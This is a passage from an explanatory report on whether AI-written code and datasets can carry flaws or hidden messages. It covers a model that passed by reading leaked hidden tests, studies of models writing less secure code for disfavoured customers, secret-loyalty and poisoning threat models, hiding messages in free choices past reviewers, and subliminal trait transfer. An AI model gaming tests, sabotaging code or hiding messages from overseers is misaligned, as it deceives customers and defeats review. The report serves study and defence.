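Roesner and Kohno also saw misbehaviour they hadn't tried to cause. In early runs, Sonnet 4.5 found the hidden tests and reference solutions, which the Hyperagents setup had accidentally left accessible, and used them to pass. This didn't put a flaw in any product, but a general model that does this while building a product could deliver something that passes its acceptance test without doing the job.

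### Less secure code for some customers

The most discussed evidence from a released model is in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. The study tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied the description of the customer in its instructions. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the code. CrowdStrike sent each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model then scored the security of each program from 1 to 5.

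With no description of the customer, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. The rate rose to 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system in a region that is politically sensitive in China. That is an increase of 8 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate. (Earlier coverage gave a larger effect: OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions nearly twice as many flaws for some groups.)

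The headline figure is not strong evidence on its own. Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so 27.2% corresponds to 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. If the answers were independent of each other, chance would produce an increase that large in roughly one comparison out of 60, and CrowdStrike had 120 versions to compare with the plain one. About two such results would therefore be unsurprising even if the descriptions had no effect. (The true number is probably somewhat lower, because every version used the same tasks.)

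CrowdStrike found several significant increases, and they involved subjects the Chinese government treats as sensitive. This pattern is more telling, but the company published the rate for only one of these cases. In the cybersecurity newsletter *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out the worst results, and assumed that the unpublished rates were lower. He also noted that a Western open model produced vulnerable code in 16% of cases, not far below R1's normal 19%.

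The scoring adds some uncertainty. A CrowdStrike employee scored 85 of the answers by hand and found that the language model used for scoring was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Its 9% error rate is about as large as the effect. Random errors would tend to hide a real difference, but the model could have created a false one if it was more likely to mark the same code as vulnerable when the program mentioned sensitive subjects.

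In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a complete website for a persecuted minority, and the site had severe flaws every time. In the example CrowdStrike describes, anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for one banned religious group, while Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes R1 worked out a detailed plan in its visible reasoning and then declined. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model's parameters.

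CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, a version of Meta's Llama into which DeepSeek had distilled R1. The results were much the same, and often more extreme, though the company gives no figures for this. If the company is right, a distilled model can pick up its teacher's uneven treatment of customers, which is particularly relevant to narrow products made by distillation.

CrowdStrike sells security software and ends the report by offering a free trial, so it benefits when people worry about AI-written code. Even so, it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained its model to write insecure code, and suggests emergent misalignment instead. Chinese law requires AI services to follow official values. Training R1 to follow them may have led it to associate certain groups with something bad, and that association may have affected its code.

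The code might also be worse for more mundane reasons. A model that has learned to refuse a subject might give a weaker answer when it doesn't quite refuse. It may have seen fewer examples of good code related to these subjects. Or any irrelevant detail about a customer might make the code worse.

### Attempts to confirm the finding

*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested something close to the last of these explanations by asking seven models, including DeepSeek-R1, for code in neutral terms and in the language of eight industries, such as health care and nuclear power. One model returned nothing. For the other six, scanning tools flagged 14.0% of the programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% of those from industry prompts, a difference that could easily be chance. No industry stood out. The choice of model mattered more, with rates from 11.6% to 16.1% among the models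 that always delivered a program.

So irrelevant details don't make code worse in general. However, the study did not include politically sensitive subjects, and R1 wrote code for only 43% of its prompts. The scanners also missed flaws in 24 of the 90 programs that the two authors read from categories where the scanners had flagged nothing.

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes the most direct attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's result, which failed. Aditya Singh and a colleague who posts as gersonkroiz compared two of the sensitive descriptions with a neutral one. They used a language model as judge, as CrowdStrike had, then switched to yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. They also tested whether R1 became worse at programming overall, and used an automatic scanner to check its responses to 282 prompts from an existing security test.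 They saw no noticeable difference in any of these tests.

They don't regard this as a refutation, because CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and neither of them has a background in security. Their tests were also fairly small, with 100 answers per description in the first. If CrowdStrike's rates are right, a comparison of that size would miss the difference about seven times out of ten, and one with 282 answers would miss it more than a third of the time.

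Their judge rated about 85% of R1's programs as vulnerable even with the neutral description, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%. The tasks or the standards must have been very different, and a rate that high leaves little room for an increase. One commenter looked through the programs and agreed that most were insecure.

Two newer studies report a similar effect in other Chinese models. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the US defence contractor Booz Allen, compared four of them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the instructions mentioned a US government agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, and Kimi K2.5's did not change. Claude's code also depended on the customer, but its score fell by 18%, meaning that the code became more secure.

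Booz Allen found no backdoors and has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It still recommends that the US government ban Chinese models, and it advertises its own ability to test them. According to a technical appendix, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities because the models refused so many requests. If a model tends to refuse some tasks for one customer but not for another, the remaining programs can't be compared fairly. Booz Allen also claims there that the Chinese models refused every task in a set about China, but its own chart shows no refusal rate above 80%.

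The other study, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), comes from Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models. It reports that Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write a hackable app for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. Explicitly asking for secure code did not help. With that request, the US contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer.

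Hirundo then altered the model's parameters to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the differences disappeared. On ten other coding tasks, the altered model produced working apps as often as the original. This is the closest thing to an experiment on the cause, and it suggests that the political training and the weaker code are linked inside the model. The link could be accidental or deliberate, since the same procedure might remove either.

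Hirundo publishes the altered model, so it has an interest in this result. By 1 November, the news site anoni.net had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team (*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, 2026).

Some models probably write somewhat worse code for some customers, but the size of the effect in R1 is very uncertain, and none of this shows that a model planted a flaw to achieve a goal. The cause may not matter much to a buyer. A hospital that tests a general developer with neutral prompts and then commissions software under its own name could receive code that differs in quality from the code it tested. CrowdStrike advises testing a coding assistant in the setting where it will work, which would help whatever the cause.

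### Secret loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty would covertly serve one party across many situations, without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most serious long-term form of tampering. A backdoored general developer might insert the same flaw whenever a certain word appears, while one with a secret loyalty could work out for itself which products to weaken and choose a different flaw for each. Both may originate in poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne argue that data which gives today's models a simple bias could lead a more capable model to scheme.

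Their report opens with a fictional story set in late 2028, in which AI writes about 95% of new code at the top US technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers poison public code that an American AI company uses for training. The company's coding agent then writes subtle flaws into American software, at a rate low enough to look normal. Somebody finds out after nine months, and the country has to rewrite years of work because nobody can tell the good code from the bad. By the report's own definitions, the agent has a backdoor rather than a secret loyalty, because it acts only when it detects American software.

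The report's evidence is about simpler attacks. It includes the experiments with 250 documents and one case from outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained R1 on that text, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. The case shows that an individual can influence a major model through public data, but it affected what the model would refuse, not the quality of its code.

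Banerjee and Aarne think that governments are the most likely attackers, followed by insiders at AI companies. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. One of their precedents is Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which engine software recognised official tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. The software was a narrow product, and people hid this function in it on their employer's behalf.

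They also consider a model that has acquired its own aims and tampers with its successor's training. Such a model would have many opportunities, because current models already contribute so much to building the next ones.

Banerjee and Aarne do not claim that any existing model has a secret loyalty. They wrote in June 2026 that models lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation needed to scheme for an attacker, and they expected this might change soon. This is also an assessment, not a test result.

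If a loyal model kept its flaws within the normal range, as the agent in the story does, investigators would need a great deal of code to notice them. Suppose 19% of a model's programs are normally vulnerable, but the rate is 20% for one targeted customer. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an investigator would need about 25,000 programs written for that customer and 25,000 comparable ones written for others. For a gap as large as the one CrowdStrike reported, about 400 of each would be enough. Detecting the difference would show only that one customer was getting worse code, and the investigator would need other evidence to establish whether anybody had intended it.

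## How often is AI-written code insecure by accident?

General models often leave security flaws in code even when nobody has tampered with the models or stands to gain from the flaws. In tests that focus on common programming mistakes, between a quarter and four fifths of the finished programs have had a flaw, depending more on the test than on the model. An investigator who suspects sabotage has to distinguish it from these accidents.

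### Three early studies

The first well-known study tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues at New York University gave it 89 unfinished programs, chosen because an obvious way to finish each one would introduce a known type of flaw. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot completed were vulnerable.

In 2022, Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave security-related tasks, such as encrypting a message, to two groups, one with an AI assistant and one without. The people with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026) attributes this to the polish of AI-written code, which people check less carefully than their own rough drafts.

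Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C, and those with an AI assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without one.

These results conflict less than they seem, because the studies measured different things. Pearce's team measured how often Copilot wrote insecure code on tasks designed to invite it, with no programmer to correct it and no comparison with people. A 40% failure rate could be better or worse than a person's on the same tasks. The other two teams did compare people, but on different work. Encrypting a message safely depends on knowing which methods are out of date, and a beginner who doesn't know will probably accept a bad suggestion. The shopping list required handling memory carefully, which students often get wrong on their own.

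### Veracode's figures

The longest series of figures comes from Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools. In the tests described in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model writes a function from a comment explaining what it should do. There are 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. Every function can be written securely or insecurely, and the prompts contain no security guidance. Veracode uses its own scanner to judge the results.

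Three of the four flaws involve text from a user. In SQL injection, a program pastes the text into a database command, so the text can change what the command does. In cross-site scripting, a web page displays the text in a way that makes the browser run it as code. Log injection lets someone forge entries in a program's records. The fourth flaw is weak cryptography, such as an outdated encryption method.

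A narrow product can avoid some of these flaws. The hospital's scan sorter, for example, isn't vulnerable to cross-site scripting if it has no web page. But the files from a CT scanner also contain text, such as the patient's name, and the sorter might write that text to a log or pass it to a database. A reviewer couldn't tell this from the sorter's task and would have to trace where the text goes.

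The table shows the percentage of tasks for which models wrote secure code in Veracode's three editions of 2026.

| | Spring | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86 | 87 | 87 |
| SQL injection | 82 | 83 | 84 |
| Cross-site scripting | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Log injection | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| Reported average | 55 | 56 | 62 |

The average depends heavily on which flaws Veracode chose. With only the first two flaws, the spring average would have been 84%, and with only the other two it would have been 14%. The test also doesn't support Veracode's statement that nearly half of all AI-written code contains known flaws, because every task in it gives the model a chance to make one of four mistakes, while much of the code in a real program gives no such chance.

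Models probably do better on the first two flaws because following a familiar pattern is enough to avoid them. To avoid log injection, a programmer has to trace text from the user through the program to the log, a kind of reasoning Veracode thinks is beyond current models. The test may also make this unnecessarily hard, since a model that writes a single function might not see how the rest of the program treats the text.

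In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (July 2026), models that reason step by step before they answer averaged 56%, against 51% for the others. Model size made little difference. Models specialised in coding averaged 51% and general ones 52%, so a company would not have got more secure products by using a coding model instead of a general one to build them.

The best score on Veracode's test has not risen steadily. GPT-5 Mini reached 72% in October 2025, but GPT-5.5 led the July 2026 report with 68%. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place with "a record 73%". It gave the previous high as 68%, overlooking GPT-5 Mini's 72%. If the test still has 80 tasks, each is worth 1.25 points, so 72% and 73% differ by about one task.

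The rise in the average from 56% to 62% is also hard to interpret. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, notes that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so some of the gain may come from strong new models. He also found that the October results for the four flaw types average only 50.4%. With an equal number of tasks for each type, that figure should match the overall average. The spring results have the same mismatch, with 49% for the flaw types and 55% overall.

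The four results by flaw type rose by only about one point on average between July and October, mostly because of cross-site scripting, while the reported overall average rose by six. Vonk found no explanation for the difference in Veracode's post or press release. The results by flaw type may include older models that the overall average leaves out, in which case the newest models may have improved by more than the table suggests.

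Even a real drop in the flaw rate may not reduce the total number of flaws. If the share of tasks with a flaw falls from 44% to 38% while the amount of AI-written code doubles, the number of flaws rises by 73%.

### Whole programs

A scanner looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it, so it can raise false alarms and miss real flaws. *BAXBENCH* (2025) instead tests programs by running and attacking them. Models were asked to write 28 web services with each of 14 frameworks (ready-made foundations for web software), or 392 programs in all. For one service, a calculator, the testers send 3 + 4 − 2 and expect 5. Then they send a calculation big enough to tie up the server and a piece of code in place of a calculation, both of which a secure program rejects.

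The best model wrote a correct and secure program 35% of the time, and the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked. The true share with flaws was probably higher, since the attacks may have missed some.

Programmers more often add features to existing software than write something new. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 cases in which a person had written a feature insecurely and somebody had later fixed the security flaw. For each case, they took the version before the fix, deleted the feature and asked a coding agent to write it. The software averaged 236,000 lines, and the missing feature with its security fix averaged 175 lines.

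Each task has two sets of tests, one for whether the feature works and one for whether it is secure. The researchers checked that the original insecure human code passed the first set and failed the second, and that the repaired version passed both. They also read every security test and rewrote any that would have rejected a secure solution just because it differed from the official fix. The agents received a general reminder about security, but the task descriptions didn't mention the flaw.

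The agent that completed the most tasks, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working features for 57% of the tasks, and working features that were also secure for 11.8%. About four fifths of its working features were therefore insecure.

In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular framework for websites. The repaired human version does some extra work when an account has no usable password, so the response takes about as long as usual. The agent's version answered at once in that case, so an outsider could learn which usernames exist by timing the responses. It accepted and rejected passwords correctly, so someone who tested only whether it worked would have missed the flaw.

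Newer models do considerably better on these tasks. The security company Endor Labs reported in April 2026 that, with the coding agent Cursor, the share of working and secure solutions rose from 7.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 22.9% for Opus 4.7. The table compares the 2025 result with results for newer models that Compagna reported for Endor Labs in September (*GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, 2026). The last column is the difference between the previous two. All figures are percentages of tasks.

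| Model and agent | Working | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent (2025) | 57.0 | 11.8 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6 | 20.1 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7 | 32.4 | 41.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1 | 34.1 | 48.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2 | 36.9 | 50.3 |

The chance that a working feature is secure roughly doubled, from 21% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 42% for Fable 5.1. But the share of tasks that ended in a working, insecure feature hardly changed, because the newer models also complete many tasks that used to defeat them. A feature that doesn't work usually goes back for repair, while one that works may go straight into the product. (The comparison is rough, since Endor Labs left out some tasks whose security tests it considered too strict.)

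Endor Labs also tries to exclude solutions that a model remembered or looked up, because the SusVibes tasks come from public software and a model may have seen the official fix during training. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that excluding these solutions lowered Opus 5's security score from 46.4% to 32.4%. The higher score would overstate how well Opus 5 handles software it has never seen.

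*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a similar result for four other models. They solved 83% to 95% of 200 tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to test for. Checkmarx, another security company, paid for the study but said it had not designed the tests or influenced the conclusions.

### Asking for secure code

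Zhao and colleagues tested a simple possible remedy, telling the model what to avoid, with Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent. When they named the type of flaw, the share of features that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When they instead had the agent choose the likely risks from a list before writing any code, that share rose to 14.5%, but the share that worked, whether secure or not, fell from 57% to 50%. Some features became secure, while others that had been secure stopped working.

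Amplifying, which studies the choices that coding agents make, got much better results in a small test of 12 sessions. When told the security requirements, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each met about 84% of the main ones. Both models are newer than Claude 4 Sonnet, and the tasks may also have been easier. They tested for familiar problems such as SQL injection and unauthorised access to administrator functions, whereas many of the SusVibes flaws depend on details of a large existing program.

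This is a reason to write specific security requirements into the scan sorter's specification. A developer can build, and a reviewer can test, a requirement such as "No user without a login may read the scan list." An instruction to "follow good security practice" leaves the developer to work out what could go wrong, which the SusVibes agents had difficulty doing.

### Comparison with human programmers

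None of these rates shows whether AI writes less secure code than people do. Every SusVibes task comes from a feature that a person first wrote insecurely, so the original programmers would score 0% for security, below even the 3.8% of the weakest combination in the 2025 test. The benchmark leaves out the many other features that those programmers presumably wrote without known flaws.

*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues) comes closer to a direct comparison. It uses 105 C and C++ tasks from 41 open-source projects and puts each agent in the situation in which a person had introduced a flaw. Libraries that read medical images often use these languages, so such mistakes could matter for a scan sorter too. This design can show whether agents repeat particular human mistakes, but not whether agents or people make fewer mistakes overall, because it also starts from cases in which a person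 failed.

A fair comparison would give people and models the same random sample of ordinary programming tasks and judge all the results the same way. The studies by Perry's and Sandoval's teams came closest, but they compared people working with and without an AI assistant. Neither compared people against a model that writes most of the code itself.

### Deliberate flaws that look like mistakes

The accidental flaws in these tests are not evidence that a model wants anything. Veracode suggests they come from how models are trained. Models learn from public code that contains many old, insecure habits, which may be why only 29% of their Java programs were secure in spring 2026. Training also rewards code that works, and insecure code usually works as well as secure code on normal inputs.

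However, frequent accidental flaws make deliberate ones harder to recognize. Suppose the hospital finds a flaw and wants to know whether the general developer, or someone who tampered with that developer, inserted it on purpose. If an honest developer makes this mistake with probability r and a dishonest one always inserts it, finding the flaw multiplies the odds that the developer is dishonest by 1/r.

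In Veracode's October results, r was about 0.82 for cross-site scripting. If the hospital had put the chance of dishonesty at 1 in 1,000, finding a cross-site scripting flaw would raise it only to about 1 in 820. For SQL injection, r was about 0.16, so the chance would rise to about 1 in 160, which would still give the hospital very little reason to accuse anyone.

If honest developers made the mistake only once in 1,000 opportunities, the same discovery would raise the chance that the developer was dishonest to about one half. Reducing accidents would therefore make sabotage easier to recognise, as well as being worthwhile in itself.

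Deliberate flaws in human-written code can also look like accidents. The flaw that exposed Dual EC's output at Juniper looked like an ordinary programming error. Investigators can look into a person's motives and contacts, but a general model has no such history, and its own explanation of why it wrote a line may be unreliable.

Products written by the same general model may also share security flaws, so someone who finds a flaw in the scan sorter will know where to look in the others. Using several models might help somewhat. Zhao and colleagues found that Kimi K2 handled cryptography better than the other three models in their test, while Gemini 3 Pro was better at access control. But more than half of the models in Veracode's July report scored between 50% and 53%, and log injection has been a weak point in every edition of the report, so different models may well produce some of the same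 flaws.

### AI tools that find and repair flaws

General models can also look for flaws and fix them. In February 2026 Anthropic released a limited preview of Claude Code Security. According to *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, it scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and recommends changes. Earlier that month, *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was especially good at finding the kinds of weakness behind major cyberattacks. That ability also helps attackers, but a supplier can use it before release, when attackers don't yet have the product.

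Some SusVibes results suggest that newer models can follow data through a large program. Veracode considers difficulty with this to be a basic weakness in AI models. In one task, the original programmers of Home Assistant, a system for controlling household devices, had made its error log available as an ordinary file, which anyone on the same network could read without logging in. Fable 5.1 read the login and file-serving code, noted that such files bypass the login check, and then wrote a version that requires a login. Compagna reports that no other combination of model and agent on Endor Labs' leaderboard solved this task securely.

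If a model leaves a flaw in a fraction f of its programs and a scanner catches a fraction s of those flaws, f(1 − s) of the programs remain flawed after repair, provided the repairs work and introduce no new flaws. The best model in Veracode's October test left a flaw in 27% of its programs. A scanner that catches 80% of those flaws would reduce that to 5.4%.

Vonk reports that Veracode reaches a similar conclusion, that a mid-range model with its scanner is safer than a top model without one. This may be true, but Veracode's test can't establish it. The test counts something as a flaw only if the scanner flags it, so the scanner catches every flaw by definition. Measuring how many flaws it misses would take another method, such as the attacks in *BAXBENCH*.

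Human review catches other flaws, but it is expensive. Fable 5.1 produced secure solutions for about $10 each in Endor Labs' test, yet Haynes (2026) estimates in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that the same run created about $7,800 of review work. Someone has to read every solution to find the secure ones. As models produce more working code for less money, review becomes a larger share of the cost, and a hospital or its supplier will be more tempted to skip it.

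Repair tools also help against sabotage, because they don't need to establish intent. A saboteur who imitates a very common mistake has a good excuse, but every scanner looks for that mistake. Scanners are more likely to miss a rarer flaw, like the one in the Django password check, but it may be harder to excuse as an accident.

This protection is weaker if the model that wrote the code also reviews it. Before writing each SusVibes feature, Claude 4 Sonnet had to choose which types of flaw were likely. It picked about seven per task, although usually only one was real. In the tasks where it then wrote a working but insecure feature, its choices included only 56% of the real types. It would probably overlook many of the same flaws when reviewing its own code.

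## Can a dataset or a design carry a hidden message?

Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. A general developer could hide messages in the datasets, programs and chip layouts it produces, all of which leave the data centre with the company's approval. A message doesn't have to change what a product does, so the scan sorter could carry one and still give every scan the right score.

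### Free choices

A product can carry a hidden message wherever its maker can choose between versions that serve the customer equally well. A choice among 2ᵏ versions can carry k bits, because each version can stand for a different string of k ones and zeros. Suppose the scan sorter reads ten independent settings from a file, and their order makes no difference. The settings can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so their order can carry log₂(3,628,800), or about 21.8, bits. That is enough to specify any one day in the next 5,000 years.

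Datasets leave much more room for a hidden message. If the general developer supplies 100,000 labelled scans for training the sorter, their order could carry about 1.5 million bits, or roughly 30,000 words of plain text. A reviewer who checked the scans one by one would find nothing wrong.

The supplier could destroy this message by shuffling the scans before training, even without knowing it was there. Sorting lists, rounding numbers and reformatting code can remove messages hidden in other free choices, as long as somebody thinks of those choices. US postal censors did similar things during the Second World War. They deleted the Xs in love letters, moved the hands of watches, replaced loose stamps and reworded telegrams. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?", suggesting that the original wording had carried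 a hidden message.

### The prisoners' problem

The modern theory grew out of arms control. In *The history of subliminal channels*, Gustavus Simmons (1998) describes a plan the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The plan relied on messages with digital signatures that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge. Simmons, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered that such signatures could carry extra information. Identifying one silo among 1,000 takes only about ten bits, so even a tiny hidden message could have revealed a missile's position.

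The danger may have been smaller in practice. According to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the NSA thought the method worked in theory but would have been easy to prevent. The article also mentions a reader who doubts Simmons's account of the treaty background.

Simmons (1984), in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, turned the discovery into a puzzle about two prisoners who want to plan an escape. They can write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and forbids code, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. A reviewer who inspects the work of a general developer is in the warden's position.

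The prisoners also attach a code to each letter to prove who wrote it, and they can hide the plan in this code. Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* shows that if the code has r bits and they use l of them for hidden text, only r − l bits protect against forgery. With 20 bits, a forger has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the code. If the prisoners use ten of those bits for their plan, the chance rises to about one in 1,000. The visible text stays the same, and under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden text would be as hard for the warden as breaking the underlying cipher.

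The cryptographer Yvo Desmedt responded with a message authentication system that provably cannot carry hidden text, and extended it to signatures. He suggested using it for treaty verification and international banking. But a signature is much simpler than a program or a neural network, so it is far easier to remove every free choice from it.

### Measuring suspicion

In 1998 another cryptographer, Christian Cachin, proposed a way to measure how detectable a hidden message is. Let P(x) be the probability that an honest maker produces the output x, and Q(x) the probability that a maker with a message to hide produces it. Cachin's measure is

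D = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. If D is zero, the two makers produce each output equally often, and no inspector can do better than guess, even with unlimited computing power.

For example, suppose honest programmers who list two settings put them in alphabetical order 60% of the time. A maker who uses the order to send random-looking bits would do so 50% of the time. Then D is 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5), or about 0.029 per choice. D adds up over independent choices. If an inspector is willing to wrongly accuse 5% of honest makers, then by Cachin's bound the inspector will miss at least 70% of dishonest makers after ten choices and at least 10% after 100. After 1,000 choices the bound gives the sender practically no protection, so short messages are much safer for the sender than long ones.

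An inspector has to know P, the habits of an honest maker, to use the measure. The only samples available for estimating P may come from the same general developer, as with reference models for detecting backdoors.

### Subliminal learning

Data can also carry information that nobody meant to put there. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that was not a list of numbers in a strict format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists and asked it in many ways for its favourite animal.

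A student model trained on numbers written by a teacher model named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). When the teacher had no favourite, the student named the same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone was not enough to cause the effect. Preferences also passed to students when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems instead of numbers.

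Misalignment passed to students in the same way. Cloud's team used a teacher misaligned by fine-tuning on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. In another test, they kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. Students became misaligned in both cases. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, one student, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed ending suffering by eliminating humanity.

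The team could not reliably find signs of the traits in the data by reading examples, asking language models to classify the data or giving a model many examples in its prompt. The effect also depended on the base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano influenced other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, therefore refers to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

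This is leakage, not steganography in Simmons's sense. Nobody asked the teacher to pass on its preference, and nothing suggests that it was trying to. The student acquired the preference through ordinary training, without decoding anything. Oskar Hollinsworth of the nonprofit FAR.AI, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Live Science that he considers such accidents more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

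### Why unrelated data can pass on a trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes the result less mysterious. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and a small change d to those parameters turns one copy into the teacher. For an input x, let J be the table that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One small training step to close this gap changes the student's parameters by

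s = ηJᵀJd,

where η is a small positive number, the step size. Multiplying the two changes together as vectors shows whether they point the same way:

d · s = η‖Jd‖².

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever x is, and it moves closer whenever d affects the output for x. This means x can be a list of numbers even if d is about owls. The argument fails if the student starts with different parameters, because most of the gap between the outputs then has nothing to do with d.

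The theorem covers only one very small training step. It doesn't establish how far the student will move towards the teacher or whether anyone will notice the trait in its behaviour. But the team also found the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits although its training included no images of them and none of the teacher's scores for the ten digits.

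The theorem does not apply to the scan sorter if the sorter is a small network that starts with random parameters, even if the general developer provides all its training scores. The theorem is much more relevant to a product that writes letters to patients, if the supplier makes it by fine-tuning a general model on letters that the same model wrote.

### Is it an artefact of the training method?

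Researchers debated how robust the effect is for much of 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) mainly examined whether it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains an add-on to the model whose size is set by a number called the rank. The researchers found that a preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weaker at higher and lower ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters.

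They also found that the effect depended on the instructions around the question. They trained one student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using the default instruction identifying the model as Qwen. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only 12.9% when tested with no instruction, not far above the original model's 8.9%. They concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a dependable channel.

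Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, disputed the finding about rank. Nief's team had used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, for every rank. When Feng's team tuned it for each rank separately, low ranks picked up the trait too. High ranks and full fine-tuning needed more data. With 10,000 examples they did not pick up the trait at all, whatever the learning rate, but every rank acquired it with 250,000, and full fine-tuning came close to the others with a million. Repeating the same 10,000 examples up to 40 times helped less than adding about 16,000 new ones.

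So the effect is not just a product of low-rank adaptation, although that method produces it with much less data. The finding about instructions still stands, because Feng's experiments did not vary them. That finding is not very reassuring, since a test in the wrong setting could miss the trait, just as it could miss emergent misalignment.

An independent replication also suggests that the effect is real but uneven. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed it in Qwen2.5-7B and extended it to politicians and chess moves. In one case, the student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Yet some animals became less popular after training on numbers from a teacher that favored them, and the French model Ministral 8B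 hardly changed.

It is too early to call Ministral immune. Nief's team saw no effect in Llama 3.1, but in other experiments that summer, student models based on the 8-billion-parameter version named the target animal almost every time.

### Meaning or noise?

Those experiments come from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), which investigates what kind of signal the numbers contain. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Someone who knew about such associations could look for them in the data. Or the link between cats and certain numbers might be an accident of one model's parameters.

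Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to a model's parameters and using the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should weaken the signal if it depends on meaningful associations, but strengthen it if it depends on accidental links, because noise should create more of them. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, which supports the explanation based on accidental links. They point out that they tried only one version of this test, on two fairly small models, and that it doesn't prove noise is the main cause in unaltered models.

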